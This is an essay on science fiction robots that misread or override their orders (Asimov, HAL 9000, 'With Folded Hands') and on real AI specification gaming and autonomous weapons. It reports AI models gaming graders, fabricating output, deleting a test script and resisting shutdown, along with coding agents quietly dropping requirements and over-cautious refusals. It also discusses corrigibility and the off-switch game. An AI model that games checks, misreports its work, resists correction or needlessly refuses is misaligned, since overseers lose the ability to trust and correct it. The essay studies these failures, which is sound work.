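# Robots that misread their orders in science fiction, and what such stories do to public fear of AI and autonomous weapons

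## What it means for a machine to misread an order

A machine misreads an order when it carries out an instruction in a way that the person who gave it did not intend. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. Nothing breaks down, and the machinery does what the owner told it to do, but by the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsaleable stock has led to bankruptcy.

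Science fiction has told stories about robots and computers that misread their orders since the 1940s. The machine rebellion is a better-known plot, in which a machine rejects its makers' authority and pursues its own ends. The usual example is Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. People often confuse the two fears, which matters in practice because they need different remedies. A bad order calls for a better one, or for someone in a position to stop the machine, but a better order won't help once a machine has stopped taking orders.

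### Four ways an order goes wrong

The simplest failure is an order so vague or broad that many outcomes satisfy it, including some that nobody would want. The bottle factory is an example. The owner could have prevented the problem by adding one more condition ("stop when the warehouse is full"), but only by thinking of it beforehand.

Trouble also arises when people give a machine two conflicting orders without saying which takes priority. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is the famous fictional example. In other cases, the order is clear and conflicts with no other, but the machine misjudges the situation. A weapon ordered to hit tanks that fires on a tractor has misidentified the tractor rather than misunderstood the word "tank."

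In the remaining case, the machine's output shows that it understood what people asked for, but the machine does something else because its training pushed it harder towards another result. This is not strictly a misreading, but it belongs with misread orders because the competing aim also came from the makers, who introduced it unintentionally.

Unlike a machine that misreads an order, one that rebels must want to be rid of its masters, and storytellers usually model that desire on human ambition or resentment. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that natural selection gave certain primates a drive to dominate, which an intelligent machine need not share. That is a fair objection to the rebellion plot, but it does not apply to the bottle factory, which ruins its owner without having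 any psychology.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a paper for policy makers, makes much the same distinction. Eden found that nearly all serious writers on the dangers of very capable AI dismiss the robot uprising as fantasy. They worry about an indifferent machine, one that harms people because their welfare plays no part in its goal. The distinction is probably less clear than this suggests. Some theorists Eden cites argue that a very capable system could develop a drive for self-preservation that nobody programmed. A machine that learned the wrong goal in training, and then resisted correction to protect that goal, would look much like a rebel from the outside. It would differ from a rebel in where its goal came from, and so in what its makers could have done earlier.

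### Specifications and how they fail

Engineers usually give a machine a specification rather than an order in the everyday sense. A specification is the rule, order or score that defines what the machine should achieve. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Their specification was a score for the height of the red block's underside.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to learn to stack a red block but was scored on the height of the block's underside. The arm earned the score by flipping the block over and never learned to stack. The paper counts around 60 such cases, including a boat in a racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same bonus targets and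 never finished the course. According to CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, the boat also repeatedly set itself on fire. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification in these cases, not the learning algorithm. They conclude that the wording of the task matters more as machines improve, because a strong algorithm finds the loophole, whereas a weak one may miss it and settle for something close to what the designer wanted.

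In goal misgeneralisation, a machine learns a goal that fits the training cases but leads to the wrong behaviour in new ones. This can happen even when the specification is right. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents skilfully dodged the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level (*Institutional AI*, 2026). "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in every training level, so the training could not distinguish between them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Langosco and colleagues, who demonstrated the effect in 2022, as writing that the agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". "Out-of-distribution" means in conditions that the training did not cover.

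A learned goal can also outlast the training that produced it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then retrained copies of these agents on a second object, and placed each agent in mazes with two objects to see which one it reached first. The agents were still partly drawn to the first object's features, even when the second object did not share them. These were toy agents in mazes eight squares wide, so applying the result to large commercial models is guesswork. But developers train those models in several stages too, and intend some of the stages to shape the models' values.

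Language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, often write out their reasoning, which can show when a model has understood an order but given more weight to something else. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of small jobs, including summarising an article whose file they had left empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the company Anthropic, noticed that the file was empty, opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Vague wording cannot explain this, although the prompt arguably hinted at the loophole by telling the model that the check would be loose. The study also found some specification gaming by every leading model tested in most of its eight settings, and telling a model outright not to exploit a flaw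 reduced the rate without bringing it to zero.

Their evidence suggests that training leads models to game their specifications. They compared four pairs of models in which the second model had gone through further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model gamed its specifications more often, by between 32% and 170%. More than one company's models have behaved this way. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script.

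In ordinary work, the four failures overlap. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that language models writing software reasoned their way out of requirements they had first considered meeting. One task asked for a function that repairs the failed parts of a record while preserving the good parts. The agent considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite good data, commenting that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its code failed two of 69 tests. Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types, which roughly match the ways orders fail in general: the requirement can be read another way, it conflicts with another requirement, the situation it covers will not arise, or a weaker version will do.

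Asking an agent to review its own work for mistakes helped very little. Wang and Zhang had more success when they asked the agent to act as an adviser to the people who wrote the task, identify where it had departed from their description, and then reconsider each departure. This raised the share of tasks one model solved from 44% to 50%. In the example of the overwritten record, the agent returned to the correct design, which it had considered at the start.

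### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners and newspapers call such weapons killer robots, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent. The definition depends on what the weapon does, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so the weapon need not look like the metal soldier that the nickname brings to mind. A drone whose remote pilot decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

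Diplomats have worked towards a similar definition under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed the subject since 2014. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, defines such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand. The experts adopted a final version on 4 September 2026, though Austria's delegate complained of deletions and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

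These weapons raise the problem of misread orders because they act on characteristics set beforehand. The order is given before the situation arises, so the person who switches the weapon on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Most of the safeguards in the 2025 draft address that problem. They would limit the area, the duration and the types of target, require a way to switch the weapon off in time, and forbid its use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects. Only one provision comes close to addressing the fear of rebellion, by requiring that the system not significantly alter its own mission without a person's intervention.

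### From folk tales to an engineering problem

Stories of dangerously obedient servants are much older than computers. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a lazy boy uses his master's spell to make a broom fetch water. The tub overflows, but the boy has forgotten the words that stop the broom, and it keeps fetching water until his master returns and stops it. No one rescues the old couple in W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", from the beginning of the twentieth century. They wish on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the son has died in an accident there and that the company offers £200 in sympathy. They wish him back, something knocks at the door in the night, and they use the last wish to make it go away.

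Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) is about rebellion rather than misreading. Its artificial workers understand their masters well enough, and kill most of humanity. The play also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour, so the word was associated with rebellion from the start.

Wiener took the tales of obedience as a fair description of machines. By 1960 a program that learned to play checkers could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener argued that such a machine acts faster than its makers can follow, so they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. If they cannot interfere once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins "on points" but sacrifices national survival.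 The danger he described combines two faults, an incomplete statement of the purpose and no way to step in. Either alone may be survivable, since the apprentice's order did harm only because he could not call off the broom.

A few years later, Wiener retold both tales in *God and Golem, Inc*. In both, he wrote, magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to be the same, so if the survival of one's own side is to count in a war game, somebody has to write it into the definition of victory. He put limited trust in fail-safe devices because they guard against dangers that people have already recognised. Only his expectation of literal-mindedness has dated. The coding agents that Wang and Zhang studied err in almost the opposite direction, by reading a plain requirement loosely.

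Wiener did not separate the fear that machines will misread orders from the fear that they will turn on people. In the 1960 article he also discusses the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's forecast that machines would come to dominate humanity. He compares the owner of an intelligent machine to a Roman with a clever Greek slave, arguing that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. His list of literal-minded spirits even includes the genie of the *Arabian Nights* who vows to kill the fisherman who frees him, although that genie has not misread an order.

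In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop spelling out procedures and would instead express their wishes to "intention-understanding programs" that worked out the rest. This is close to how people now use coding agents. Minsky saw three risks in it. A servant that is free to choose its methods may misinterpret the goal, as in his examples of Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". People also deceive themselves when they say that they know what they want and merely cannot express it. When he revised the text for the web, he added, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." This point goes deeper than Wiener's, since Wiener mostly wrote as though the true purpose existed and only needed to be stated in full.

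Minsky thought the ultimate risk lay in programs that make themselves more powerful, because a slight accident of design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples came from science fiction and included the caretaker robots of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the computer of D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, HAL, and the Mailman of Vinge's own novel. The first three override people in pursuit of a purpose those people gave them, while the Mailman has ambitions of its own. Minsky thus moves from misread orders to rebellion without noting the difference. The stories make this easy to do, because a machine that serves its makers' purpose over their protests has in practice taken control from them.

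Classifying such a story or incident requires identifying the exact order and why it failed. The order may have been badly worded or conflicted with another order, the machine may have misunderstood the situation, or its training may have instilled something stronger than the order. Whether a real system could fail in the same way is a separate question. So is what the public took from the case, since an audience can watch a film about a misread order and come away afraid of a rebellion.

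## Conflicting orders in Asimov's "Runaround" and 2001: A Space Odyssey

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was bored with the usual plot of the magazines he had grown up with, in which robots turned on their makers. He wanted "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". The computing consultant Roger Clarke quotes this remark in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part study that treats the stories as tests of an engineering design.

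The manufacturers in Asimov's stories build the Three Laws of Robotics into every robot's brain. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law makes it obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law makes it protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the others. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov said the wording came from his editor, John W. Campbell, in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell thought the Laws were already implicit in the early stories. A robot built this way is not supposed to be able to rebel, so the trouble in Asimov's stories mostly comes from how robots weigh and interpret what people tell them.

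### A casual order on Mercury

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, travel to a disused mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. The photocell banks that protect the station from the heat are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their only modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back. Donovan has plotted its position by radio for two of those hours, during which it has gone around the pool four times in a rough circle.

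The men can't fetch the selenium themselves, because their suits protect them for only about twenty minutes in direct sun. They ride two clumsy old robots through the mine tunnels and come out about three miles from the pool. Speedy lopes up to them, swaying, spouts nonsense and a bit of Gilbert and Sullivan, and dashes off again. Donovan thinks the robot is drunk. Powell asks him for the exact words of his order. Donovan had told Speedy that they needed selenium and where to find it, then said "Go get it." He didn't make the order urgent because the job was routine.

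Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. The Laws act in a robot's brain as "potentials", pushes that vary in strength. A casual order sets up only a weak push to obey. Speedy costs as much as a battleship, so its makers have given it an unusually strong push to protect itself. Volcanic gas seeping out near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, so the danger grows as the robot approaches. Speedy circles at the distance where the two pushes are equal.

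### Where the robot stops

In a simple model of Powell's explanation, the order pulls the robot towards the pool with constant strength *O*, and the danger pushes it back with strength *D/r*, where *r* is the distance from the pool and *D* combines the amount of gas with the robot's aversion to it. The robot advances while *O* is greater than *D/r* and stops approaching where they are equal, at *r = D/O*. Asimov gives no figures for the potentials, so the table uses invented ones.

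| Situation | *O* | *D* | Robot halts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order, ordinary Third Law | 2 | 2 | 1 mile |
| Casual order, strengthened Third Law | 2 | 6 | 3 miles |
| The same, with extra gas | 2 | 10 | 5 miles |
| Urgent order, strengthened Third Law | 12 | 6 | half a mile |

The distance at which the robot halts depends only on the ratio between its aversion to danger and the strength of its order. If the makers triple the aversion, the robot halts three times as far from the centre, and an order three times as urgent brings it back to where it was. In this model no order is urgent enough to take the robot to the exact centre, because *D/r* grows without limit as the robot approaches, but the robot only has to reach the edge of the pool. If the edge is a quarter of a mile from the centre, the danger there has a strength of 24, and under any stronger order the robot reaches the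 selenium.

The engineers' first plan fails because the balance is stable. In the second row of the table, the order has a strength of 2. At four miles the danger has a strength of only 1.5, so the robot moves in. At two miles the danger has a strength of 3, so the robot backs out. If it is disturbed in either direction, it returns to three miles. Donovan can't strengthen the order because Speedy has stopped listening, so he proposes increasing the danger instead. The men fetch jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, and have their old robots throw them so that they smash behind Speedy. Speedy retreats towards the men, but returns to its circle once the gas drifts away. The men had wasted hours only "establishing new equilibriums", as Powell puts it.

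The model explains why the robot would stop three miles out, but not why it runs in a circle. Every point on the circle is as good as any other, and neither of the two forces pushes the robot sideways, so on their own they would leave it standing still. Asimov explains both the running and the drunken behavior by supposing that a perfect balance between the forces disorders half the robot's brain.

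Powell invokes the First Law by walking out into the sun until he has gone too far to get back, then calling to Speedy that he is dying. The old robot he rode out on reacts first. It follows him even though its makers have forbidden it to move without a rider and he orders it to stop. Speedy then recovers and carries him into the shade. Afterwards Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and it returns in 42 minutes. Because the pool is different, the story doesn't show whether an urgent order would have outweighed the danger from the gas at the original one.

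Donovan's tone of voice determined how strongly his order bound Speedy, and no one told the robot that both men would die without the selenium. If Donovan had added one sentence explaining this, the First Law would presumably have applied from the start, since it forbids a robot to let people die by failing to act.

### Weights and rankings

Unlike HAL 9000's two conflicting orders, the Laws that govern Speedy have a stated priority. Powell recites them as a ranking in which obedience comes before self-protection, with no exception for orders given casually. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have walked straight into the gas and either returned with the selenium or corroded on the way, instead of circling. The plot therefore requires at least the lower two Laws to act as weights rather than strict ranks. The First Law does take strict priority, as the old robot shows when it disobeys Powell's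 order to stay away.

Asimov's story now has an entry in an online anthology of machine-learning papers. The editors' abstract calls the Laws a "hierarchical constraint framework", a phrase that fits their wording but poorly describes how the robot behaves.

Weighing the laws against one another has some advantages over ranking them strictly. A strict ranking would let anyone destroy a robot worth as much as a battleship by sending it on a trivial errand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out another problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is that a robot can always do something to make harm to some human being very slightly less likely. If preventing harm outranks everything else, the robot will always be doing that, and the laws about orders and self-protection will never come into play. Weights avoid this, but they don't guarantee that a robot will put orders before its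 own safety, as the Third Law seems to require, because enough danger can outweigh an order.

Roger Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical example that starves between two equal piles of hay. He suggests that a robot could escape such a deadlock by choosing an option arbitrarily and sticking to it, or by moving a short distance in any direction and reconsidering. The second method would save the donkey, because one step towards either pile makes that pile more attractive, but it would fail for Speedy, whose balance is stable, so that it returns after a step in any direction. Choosing at random and sticking to the choice would work, but the robot's makers would have to accept that chance decides whether it dissolves.

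### "Go lose yourself"

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), tone of voice causes the opposite trouble. At a research base in the asteroids, robots called Nestors keep rushing into radiation fields to rescue technicians who are in no real danger, and the gamma rays destroy the robots' brains. The base therefore obtains a few Nestors with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm humans but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Gerald Black, a tired young physicist, loses his temper with one of these, insults it and tells it to go lose itself. It hides among 62 identical robots on a visiting cargo ship, and when investigators question them, all 63 deny being the missing one.

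Black meant only that the robot should leave him alone. The company's mathematician, Peter Bogert, points out that nobody can now cancel the order, because Black gave it with the greatest possible urgency and had the most authority over the robot. In the Mercury model, this makes *O* enormous. Both robots can judge the importance of an order only by how it sounds, so one gives too little weight to Donovan's vital order and the other gives far too much to Black's empty phrase.

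The company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, has to find the Nestor by experiment. She drops a weight towards a man in a chair and deflects it at the last moment, expecting that only robots with the full First Law will have to jump. All 63 jump, because the Nestor imitates the rest. She then tells the robots that deadly electric cables lie in their path, which ought to stop only the Nestor. None of them moves, because the Nestor has persuaded the others overnight that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody. For the third test, Calvin keeps the robots apart and tells them that gamma rays lie between them and her, but uses harmless infrared. Only the Nestor jumps, because the Nestors at the base have learnt enough physics to tell the difference.

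Calvin also finds a loophole in the shortened First Law. A Nestor could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the law, because it would know it was quick enough to catch the weight. It could then decide not to catch it, since the shortened law doesn't require a robot to prevent harm, and the man would die without the robot having broken the law. Engineers would now call this specification gaming. Asimov described it in 1947, in a story where the problem starts with a customer's reasonable request to remove an inconvenient clause.

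The story then moves from the misread order to the robot's resentment. Calvin believes that the Nestor resents taking orders from creatures it thinks inferior, and the ending largely supports her. When she identifies it, the robot advances on her, muttering that it is intelligent and that no master must find it, and forces her to the ground before Black knocks it out with gamma rays. Asimov had set out to avoid robots that turn on their makers, but seven years later he had written one whose rebellion grows out of a misread order.

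### How a plot device became a safety proposal

Asimov acknowledged that the Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts that new stories needed. They nevertheless influenced people who worked on real robots. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov, and later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. By 1993 Roger Clarke thought the Laws were so familiar to roboticists and programmers that they influenced the field "if only subconsciously". Asimov himself wrote in a 1981 magazine article that his ready answer, when people asked whether his Laws would really govern robots, was yes. In 2007 the South Korean government announced a charter of robot ethics, and an official said that it might reflect the Laws.

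Asimov's Three Laws are appealing because they are short, resemble ordinary morality, and seem to settle who is in charge. But they assume that a robot can recognise harm, or even a human being, which is the hardest part. The stories refer to "positronic" brains with the Laws built in, and no one has ever had to say how a builder would give a machine that ability.

Clarke concludes that the stories disprove the idea Asimov started from, and that no set of rules will reliably control robots. He draws on far more than "Runaround". In one story an operator tells a robot to pull a control bar towards it "firmly", and the robot is so much stronger than a person that it bends the bar and wrecks the mechanism. In another, a murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and a different robot serve it, so neither knows that it is poisoning anyone. Clarke tries to repair the Laws by adding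 rules that the stories assume but don't state, such as one that no robot may help to build another that is free of the Laws. The list gets longer and less clear, and he doubts that even the long version would be enough.

In 1985, Asimov himself added a "Zeroth Law" that puts humanity as a whole above any individual. Clarke thinks it makes matters worse. A robot can see that a person is injured, but it has to estimate harm to humanity, and the robots in the late novels decide they are better at this than people are.

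Asimov chose failures that made good plots, so his stories don't show how often a rule-bound machine would go wrong. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim that rules are reliable. "Runaround" is a weak counterexample because it depends on an imaginary brain in which the Laws have adjustable strengths. The poisoned milk is much stronger because it requires only that a machine know less than the person giving it orders, which is true of every machine so far. Clarke wrote before machine learning took over the field and was criticizing rules that engineers write by hand, but the milk would fool a trained system just as well.

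Later principles for robots have tended to put the duties on people. In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed that humans should not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards. A British working group wrote in 2010 that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and that nobody should design robots mainly to kill, "except in the interests of national security". That exception shows why the First Law is of little use in a debate about autonomous weapons. A weapon that obeyed the Law could not attack anyone, so adopting it would amount to a ban, and a government that wants such weapons will not adopt it.

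### What HAL does, and two explanations for it

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 is in charge of a ship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake and three others are in hibernation. HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and the secrecy around it, and moments later reports that a part of the antenna aimed at Earth is about to fail. The astronauts bring the part in and find nothing wrong. Controllers on Earth conclude that HAL has made a mistake, but HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole outside the ship, switches off the hibernating astronauts' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. HAL tells him, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize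 it," a line that NPR's *Cineplexity* replayed in September 2026.

Bowman forces his way in through an airlock and removes HAL's memory units one by one while the computer pleads with him. A recorded message then plays, in which an official, Heywood Floyd, explains that the ship is following a signal from an alien object found on the Moon and that HAL was the only one on duty who knew. No one in the film connects this with what HAL did. A viewer who knows only the film will most naturally conclude that the computer made an error, could not admit it and killed to avoid being switched off.

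Arthur C. Clarke's books give the other explanation. In his novel *2001* (1968), written alongside the film, the planners hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole because they fear the men might give something away when talking to Earth, according to the study guide Shmoop's *Need to Know*, a summary of the chapter of that name. HAL knows the purpose and has to keep it secret, although its work and design depend on accurate information. LitCharts' *2001*, another study guide, attributes HAL's errors to the strain between truth and "the concealment of truth". HAL might still have coped if the astronauts had not threatened to disconnect it, which it took to be death. In Clarke's sequel, *2010*, HAL's designer investigates and reaches much the same diagnosis. HAL had been told to process information without distortion and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, but nobody had told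 it how to do both.

On this account, HAL is a clear case of conflicting orders, and the fault lies with officials who never appear on the ship. With the crew dead, HAL would have nobody to deceive, so it could report accurately, keep the secret and finish the mission. Killing them satisfies every order HAL has and violates only the unstated assumption that the crew should survive.

Viewers still tend to remember HAL as a rebel, even when they know the explanation that its orders conflicted. Shmoop summarises the conflict, then immediately places HAL in a line of dangerous artificial people that starts with Frankenstein's monster. Roger Clarke, who wrote two long articles on how robots misapply their rules, describes HAL as trying to "wrest control of the spacecraft" from Bowman. The film encourages this view by giving HAL a calm voice and an unblinking red eye, and in its best-known scene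 a man gives an order and HAL refuses it. The order that caused the trouble was given before the story begins, and the audience hears of it only after HAL has been disconnected, in a speech about something else.

People remember HAL in different ways. On the NPR programme, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel chose HAL as an example of machines that have "unintended consequences" despite their makers' good intentions, which is close to how the novel presents HAL. The programme as a whole was about films in which AI comes to kill us, and its opening examples were *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

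HAL does partly rebel, because it defies the crew, even if it does so for the sake of the mission. That motive makes no practical difference to anyone locked outside the ship. But someone who wanted to prevent a similar failure would learn more from HAL's conflicting orders than from its menacing appearance. The planners could have told the crew the truth, or let HAL say that there were matters it could not discuss.

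### What carries over to trained machines

The idea in "Runaround" that has aged best is that a robot weighs its orders against each other numerically. Designers who want a machine to learn several things at once commonly combine them into a single weighted score. A delivery robot might gain points for progress and lose points for collisions. If the collision penalty is too heavy, the robot learns to hang back or not to move at all. Engineers have also steered robots by treating the goal as attracting the robot and each obstacle as repelling it, which is almost exactly how Powell explains Speedy's behavior, and such robots do get stuck where the two forces cancel out. Developers train language models both to help and to avoid doing harm, and a model trained too heavily to avoid harm refuses harmless requests, much as Speedy stays back from the pool he was sent to.

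Instructions to these models also seem to act as weights. If they strictly outranked everything else, the outright ban that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried would have ended specification gaming instead of only reducing it. Developers try to teach models which party's instructions take priority, but training produces a strong tendency that enough opposing pressure can still overcome.

Powell could name the two potentials in Speedy's brain and reason about each, an advantage that engineers now lack. A trained network has no separate setting for caution or obedience. Its learned behavior is spread across millions or billions of weights, so it is much harder to tell which aim is holding the machine back.

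The robot's drunkenness in "Runaround" has no counterpart in real machines. Asimov took it from people, as he did the more drastic breakdown in an earlier story, "Liar!" (1941). There a mind-reading robot called Herbie counts disappointment as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. When Susan Calvin finds out, she recites the dilemma to it (speaking will hurt people, and so will silence) until it screams and collapses for good. Language models that learn from people's ratings also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Herbie's collapse has no such parallel. Ordinary programs can freeze when two processes each wait for the other, but a restart fixes them, and nobody has permanently disabled a language model with a paradox. Given two conflicting instructions, a model will typically follow one, blend them or point out the problem, and its prose stays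 as fluent as ever.

Conflicts between orders are harder to notice in real systems than in fiction. Donovan could see from the dots on his map that something was wrong with Speedy. The coding agents that Wang and Zhang studied sometimes dropped a requirement because it clashed with another, then handed in work that looked finished.

Customer-service assistants built on language models now commonly face a conflict like HAL's. Companies often give them confidential instructions, which they are supposed to keep secret while being honest with customers who ask related questions. Developers handle this much as the planners in *2001* should have, by letting the model decline to answer so that it can keep the secret without lying. The remedy is imperfect, because a refusal reveals that there is something to hide, and a model pressed for an answer may still make one up.

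HAL's neurosis is like Speedy's drunkenness, and the plot doesn't need it. HAL needs three things to go from conflicting orders to five attempted murders: a goal that outranks the crew's lives, control of the doors and life support, and a reason to fear disconnection. Its makers could have chosen differently on the first two. The third is less fanciful than it was in 1968, now that some language models have resisted shutdown in tests.

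## Benevolent orders carried too far in "With Folded Hands" and "Watchbird"

Unlike HAL, which kills for the sake of a mission, the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" serve only human welfare, and they pursue it until people have nothing left to do. The novelette appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, whose editor, John W. Campbell, had helped Asimov word the Three Laws. William Stoddard points out in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* that Williamson started with Asimov's helpful robots, rather than the hostile robots of older fiction, and imagined what it would be like to live with their help.

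### Three verbs and no ranking

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. He passes a new shop run by small black robots, whose nameplates read "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The humanoids call this their Prime Directive. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. When Underhill tells one that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, it answers that this is "impossible, under the Prime Directive".

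His wife, Aurora, loves the humanoid that cleans the house and does her hair, until it starts taking things away. It forbids her to cook because stoves are hot, and to sew because needles are sharp. It removes her sweets because extra weight shortens life, and her novels because the characters are unhappy. Their son loses his football and his skates. Their daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as her new teacher.

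The humanoids are right that stoves burn people, but their directive doesn't specify how much risk an activity is worth. Cooking dinner is worth the risk as long as its value to the cook is greater than the harm of an accident multiplied by its probability. If a bad burn is 10,000 times as bad as cooking dinner is good, the cook should carry on unless more than one dinner in 10,000 ends in a burn. The humanoids put no value on what people do for themselves, so they treat any risk as unacceptable.

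The humanoids put guarding people ahead of obeying them for a related reason. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive* notes that they give priority to the last clause of the directive, although the wording joins the clauses with "and". Some danger always remains to guard against, even when no one is giving orders, which was Bostrom's objection to a strictly ranked First Law. Almost any order also carries a little risk, so the humanoids obey only when safety is not involved. Underhill can send one for a doctor, but when he asks for a doorknob so that he can get into his own bathroom, it tells him that people no longer need to open doors.

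In an earlier essay, *Perfect Servants* (2006), Stoddard argues that the directive and the Three Laws rest on the same assumptions but lead to opposite results. His example from Asimov is "The Evitable Conflict", in which computers that obey the Laws plan the world economy and quietly arrange losses for executives who oppose them. Asimov presents this as good management. Stoddard reads both stories as pictures of a planned economy, with Asimov in favor of the idea and Williamson against it. Put more plainly, the two writers disagree about whether losing the freedom to choose is a harm, and neither set of rules settles that.

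### Why the inventor can't withdraw the order

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. A discovery of his had led to a war that almost wiped out life on his planet, and politicians and soldiers of fortune wanted his robots for further wars. He set out to build machines that nobody could turn to violence. A single brain, the Central, directs all of them. He built its circuits around the Prime Directive and designed it to resist tampering by anyone, including himself.

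Years later a stranger tried to kill Sledge, who toured the planet to find out why. He found people sitting idle in splendid houses. When he tried to amend the directive to let people risk their lives, the humanoids overpowered him and shipped him off the planet. He had ordered them never to touch him without his permission, but that order ranked below the directive. They told him he had become as dangerous as any other man by trying to change the directive.

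Sledge had protected his machines against misuse so thoroughly that nobody could correct them. It is hard to prevent misuse without also preventing correction, because a machine can't easily tell a thief who wants to change its rules from the inventor who regrets them. Developers of language models have a milder version of this problem, because they train a model to resist users who try to talk it out of its rules but need it to accept retraining.

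Stoddard also observes that the directive does not mention self-preservation. The humanoids protect themselves anyway, since a destroyed robot can't guard anyone. Some of the theorists Eden cites predict the same drive in real machines, and the drive does not require resentment.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, works out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, who knows this value, though the robot may not. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or let the person decide. A sensible person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so the value of waiting is found by taking the larger of *U* and 0 for each possible value of *U*, then averaging the results by their probability. The figures in the table are invented.

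| What the robot believes | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Lets the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that *U* is 10, 40% chance that it is −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| *U* is certainly 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| *U* is certainly 10, and the person wrongly refuses one time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A robot that is unsure what people want does best by letting them decide whether to switch it off. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by asking them, and if it also thinks they are poor judges, it expects a worse result from asking. The humanoids are certain, and they think people judge badly. One of them tells Underhill that human beings "lack discrimination of good and evil". Building in some doubt would help, but only in a robot that is trying to satisfy people, because a machine that only counts injuries has no reason to consult anyone.

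Sledge's last hope is a weapon that can destroy the Central from a distance. It fails because the humanoids have known about it from the beginning. They let him finish because they could use the device as a power source. Then they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having invented anything. Underhill assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

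In *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, Larry McCaffery (1991) finds a deep ambivalence about reason in *The Humanoids*, the novel that followed "With Folded Hands". But Williamson told him that the public had probably lost too much of its old optimism about technology, and that any utopia without technology was wrong-headed.

### The five conditions of the watchbird

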